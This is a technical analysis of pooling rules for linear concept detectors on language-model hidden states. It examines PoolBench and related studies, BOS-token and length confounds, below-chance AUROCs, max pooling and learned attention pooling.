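A shared BOS token has the same score in every text, so a fixed detector that reads only this token has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. Reading the first token alone is thus a simple test of the pipeline. If the AUROC clearly differs from 0.5, either the code read some other token or the texts don't all start the same way.

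Cross-validation can move the first-token AUROC slightly away from 0.5. Each fold has its own fitted detector, and different detectors can score the same BOS state slightly differently. When all the scores are ranked together, this breaks the ties between folds, and the AUROC can shift if one fold has more positive texts than another. In the Llama results, the first-token AUROCs for individual concepts range from 0.489 to 0.507.

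PoolBench's steering results are a second check. If the first token's state is the same in every text, DiffMean gives a direction of length zero, which can't steer anything. Consistent with this, the first-token steering entries are blank for most of the Llama concepts. Academic tone and depression do have entries, so their directions were not exactly zero, possibly because of rounding or because a few texts had a different first token.

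The CLS rule fails the control, with an average of 0.663. In Llama it scores 0.9868 for depression, 0.9253 for code documentation and 0.8387 for academic tone. One explanation is that it used the token after BOS, which is the first real token of the passage. Under causal attention, the state at that position can depend only on BOS and that first token. Scores this high would then mean that the opening word, or just its capitalization, is enough to tell which dataset a passage came from. This is plausible because Agarwal took the positive and negative passages for many concepts from different sources. If so, any other rule that includes early tokens could use the same cue.

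### Concepts that score below chance

For four concepts, the average AUROC over models and rules is well below 0.5: 0.389 for causation, 0.405 for hedging, 0.408 for contrast and 0.412 for legal formality. Agarwal calls these concepts near chance and concludes that the models don't represent them well at the chosen layers. But with 700 texts per class, an uninformative detector should usually score within about 0.03 of 0.5, so something other than chance is pushing the scores below 0.5.

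The way the texts were made may explain this. For these concepts, each negative passage is a positive passage with the relevant words removed or replaced. Suppose the training set contains a hedged passage about tax law and the test set contains the same passage without the hedges. The test passage shares its topic and most of its words with a positive example, so it gets a high score. If the two versions are swapped, the positive test passage gets a low score. If cross-validation often split these pairs, topic would bring the AUROC below 0.5 even if the models represented hedging.

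When AUROC is below 0.5, a less informative rule can score higher. In Llama, the first token has the best score of all 19 rules for causation (0.4990) and hedging (0.5071). This probably explains why the first token has a slightly better average rank than the last token (13.00 versus 13.12), although its AUROC is much lower (0.502 versus 0.764). A rule that came first on five concepts and last on the other twelve would have an average rank of 13.7.

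The hierarchical rule also benefits. It leads mean pooling by 0.0129 in Llama, but more than half of that lead comes from causation, hedging and conditionality, concepts on which both rules score below 0.5.

### How much the choice of rule matters

The hierarchical rule beats the last token by 0.016 on average, just above the 0.015 that Agarwal gives as the smallest reliable difference between averages. The gap is 0.003 in Llama and 0.025 in Mistral.

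The last token's poor rank exaggerates this gap. For academic tone in Llama, it ranks 15th of 19 with an AUROC of 0.9970, only 0.003 below the best rule. The paper's results for Llama also contradict its claim that the hierarchical rule wins by 0.042 to 0.113 in every model on concepts of medium difficulty. The last token beats the hierarchical rule on both conditionality (0.6927 to 0.4923) and film reviews (0.9344 to 0.8978).

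The method of building the direction seems to matter much more than the pooling rule. Averaged over all rules and concepts, DiffMean scores 0.737, logistic regression 0.731, PCA 0.706 and REPE 0.591. Agarwal compares the 0.147 gap between DiffMean and REPE with the 0.016 gap between the hierarchical rule and the last token, and concludes that the construction method matters about nine times as much.

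The ratio depends on which pairs one compares, because REPE is the worst of the four methods, while the last token is an ordinary pooling rule. Replacing DiffMean with PCA lowers the score by 0.032, as does replacing the hierarchical rule with the maximum. Replacing the hierarchical rule with the first token lowers it by 0.278. It is safer to conclude that a bad choice of method or pooling rule can make a detector much worse, while the differences among reasonable choices are small.

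### What a narrow range of lengths does

Using passages of 300 to 500 tokens reduces the length confound in mean pooling but does not remove it. In the earlier invented example, the first token's coordinate of 3,000 contributes 10 to the mean of a 300-token passage and 6 to the mean of a 500-token one. The noise from the other tokens has a standard deviation of about 0.5, so passage length is still easy to estimate from the pooled vector. Length helps a detector only if it differs between the classes.

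Agarwal allows the two texts in a rewritten pair to differ in length by at most 25 tokens. If lengths were spread evenly over the range and one class were always 25 tokens longer, ranking by length would give an AUROC of about 0.62. Removing a few hedges changes the length much less, so the effect should be smaller.

For the other ten concepts, the two classes are not matched for length. The "bureaucratic" passages come from summaries and texts of US bills, and their negatives come from restaurant and shop reviews. If most of the bills were long enough to fill the 500-token window while the reviews varied between 300 and 500 tokens, length alone would separate the classes almost perfectly. The 19 rules do not include a length-only baseline, which would show how much length matters.

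Toxicity and deference are exceptions to the length range. Deference passages have 8 to 128 tokens, so in the invented example the first token contributes 375 to the mean in the shortest passage and 23 in the longest. An effect of text length would be easiest to find here.

### Rules that treat a BOS token differently

Comparing the norm rule with the mean comes close to testing a remedy for high-norm tokens. If a high-norm first token were making the mean less accurate, the norm rule should do better, but it scores 0.0008 lower on average. The content-word rule, which should drop the BOS token and all punctuation, scores 0.0016 lower than the mean. It also drops words such as "not" and "if", so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing high-norm tokens. Still, neither result suggests that high-norm tokens make the mean much worse in PoolBench.

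The choice of layer may have contributed to this. For each model, Agarwal tried three layers and kept the one where mean pooling worked best on average, which favours layers where high-norm tokens interfere least with the mean. In Llama, which has 32 layers, she kept layer 31, by which point massive activations have usually faded. In Mistral she kept layer 16, in the middle, where a BOS token should have its full norm. Even there, the mean scores 0.7676 and the norm rule 0.7669.

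Agarwal reports that the results are stable across layers, with rank correlations of 0.961 to 0.990. These correlations cover every combination of concept and rule, so they mostly reflect that easy concepts are easy at every layer. Because concepts differ by as much as 0.57 while most rules differ by 0.02, the order of the rules could change considerably without lowering the correlation much.

PoolBench's maximum is a poor test of the BOS problem in max pooling, because PoolBench takes the maximum of each hidden-state coordinate instead of the maximum of the detector scores. The BOS token can supply the maximum only in coordinates where its value is high. In LLaMA2-7B, that would be one or two massive coordinates out of 4,096. Their pooled values would be the same in every text, so DiffMean would give them zero weight and the detector would lose only those coordinates. In LLaMA2-13B, the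 massive activation with the largest magnitude is negative and would never be the maximum.

Sinks should distort attention-weighted pooling the most, because a sink's share of the weight doesn't shrink as the text gets longer. Suppose the BOS token in the invented example receives 80% of the attention, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between texts. The pooled coordinate along s is then about 2,400, with a standard deviation of 60. A concept that raises ordinary tokens by 3 units raises the pooled vector by only 0.6.

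With 560 training texts per class, chance alone would give the DiffMean direction a component of about 3.6 along s. This component would spread the scores of new texts by about 3.6 × 60 ≈ 216 points, while the concept contributes a gap of 0.36, so the detector would perform at chance.

In Mistral's middle layer, however, attention-weighted pooling scores 0.7710, slightly above the mean. Something must have protected it, perhaps masking of the BOS token, standardized coordinates, or a classifier that learned to ignore s. The paper describes the detector behind these scores both as a logistic classifier and as a DiffMean direction. The scores of all 19 rules in Llama average 0.7384, which matches the paper's figure for DiffMean rather than its 0.7338 for logistic regression.

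### Max pooling without special tokens

For truthfulness, Sadeghi and Becker gave the model a question with a true or false answer and pooled only the answer's tokens. For sentiment, they pooled the first 120 words of a restaurant or shop review. They excluded special tokens in both cases and used no chat template.

The main detector fits its direction on last tokens and scores only the last token. The max-pooled version fits its directions the same way but scores every token and keeps the highest score, which they take to be AxBench's rule. For mean pooling, they average the states and refit the direction on the averages. All the directions come from their covariance-adjusted family, and they tuned the strength of adjustment for each version on separate data. The table gives the AUROC for the last token and the change in AUROC under the other two rules.

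| Concept | Model | Last token | Change with maximum | Change with mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.957 | −0.051 | −0.016 |
| Truthfulness | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.957 | −0.092 | −0.007 |
| Truthfulness | Gemma-3-12B | 0.969 | −0.101 | −0.013 |
| Sentiment | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.983 | −0.043 | +0.006 |
| Sentiment | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.968 | −0.078 | +0.015 |
| Sentiment | Gemma-3-12B | 0.982 | −0.054 | +0.009 |

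After correction for multiple comparisons, all six losses under the maximum are statistically significant, as are the mean's losses on truthfulness in Llama and Gemma. The mean's gains on sentiment are not significant.

Sadeghi and Becker's explanation is that a direction fitted at the last token does not transfer to every other token, because states in the middle of a text have different averages and spread, and the fit did not include them. Suppose the last token scores 3 in a positive text and 1 in a negative one. If a common word earlier in both texts scores 4, max pooling gives both texts a score of 4 and the difference is lost. This can happen even when no token has an unusual norm.

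The truthfulness results support this explanation. A first token with a high norm can't have caused those losses, which include the largest in the table (0.101), because that token belongs to the question and the pool contains only the answer. Removing special tokens therefore does not make max pooling reliable.

The sentiment result for Qwen is less clear. Qwen models have no BOS token, so the first word of the review stays in the pool, and it is probably a high-norm token. Position matters even in a model that has a BOS token. *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026) swapped the BOS token with the 16th token of each text in LLaMA2-7B, and the sink measure at the first position barely changed, from 0.932 to 0.918. Qwen has the largest loss on sentiment, but it also loses more than Llama on truthfulness, where the first word isn't in the pool.

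These results don't show that max pooling is bad for directions fitted on every token, because Sadeghi and Becker did not fit such a direction. They did try max pooling with directions fitted on averaged states, and it never beat the last token.

The two studies have conflicting results for sentiment in Llama. Mean pooling was 0.006 better than the last token in Sadeghi and Becker's study and 0.056 worse in PoolBench. The studies used different reviews, layers, fitting methods and versions of the model, so it's hard to say which difference matters. Covariance adjustment is one possible explanation, because it can reduce an effect of text length.

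### Learned attention pooling

Some detectors learn how much weight to give each token. In the simplest version, training produces a query vector q and a value vector v. Token j gets the weight

exp(q·hⱼ) / (exp(q·h₁) + … + exp(q·hₙ))

and the text's score is the average of the token scores v·hⱼ with these weights. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced this detector in 2025, and others later gave it several pairs of q and v.

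In principle, such a detector can learn to ignore a BOS token by using a q whose dot product with s is strongly negative, which makes the token's weight practically zero. But a dot product well above those of the other tokens gives the BOS token nearly all the weight. In the invented example, a q of length 1 with the earlier cosine of 1/64 gives the first token q·s ≈ 47, while the highest value among 399 ordinary tokens is about 30. Because the weights are exponential, this difference of 17 gives the first token more than 20 million times the weight of any other. The pooled state is then s in every text, so the AUROC is 0.5.

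Training may not repair this, because small changes to q leave the weights almost unchanged, so the gradient for q is close to zero. If the cosine starts at −1/64 instead, the detector ignores the first token. With random initialization, the two cases are about equally likely. A smaller q or normalized states would avoid the problem.

Bajwa and Poesio, following McKenzie and colleagues, train three copies of the detector from different random starts and average their scores. Averaging would also protect against a copy that put all its weight on the BOS token, since that copy would only add the same constant to every text's score. Bajwa and Poesio apply a token mask before any pooling, so the learned weights cover only the tokens the mask keeps.

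A search found no study that reports how much learned weight falls on BOS or other high-norm tokens. *Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (2025) comes closest, reporting that in small models trained on children's stories, plain averaging performed poorly and learned weights often concentrated on a single token. A high-norm token could cause this, but so could any token with an extreme value of q·h, because the exponential turns moderate differences in q·h into very large differences in weight.

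Learned pooling can also fail where norms play no part. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each token by its angles to 600 reference points, which removes the norm, and pools only over the model's answer, which excludes the BOS token. Learned weights still did consistently worse than a plain mean when one class was much rarer than the other. Balancing the classes helped substantially. The paper attributes this to the small number of examples of the rarer class, which means training does little to shift the weights toward the tokens that matter.
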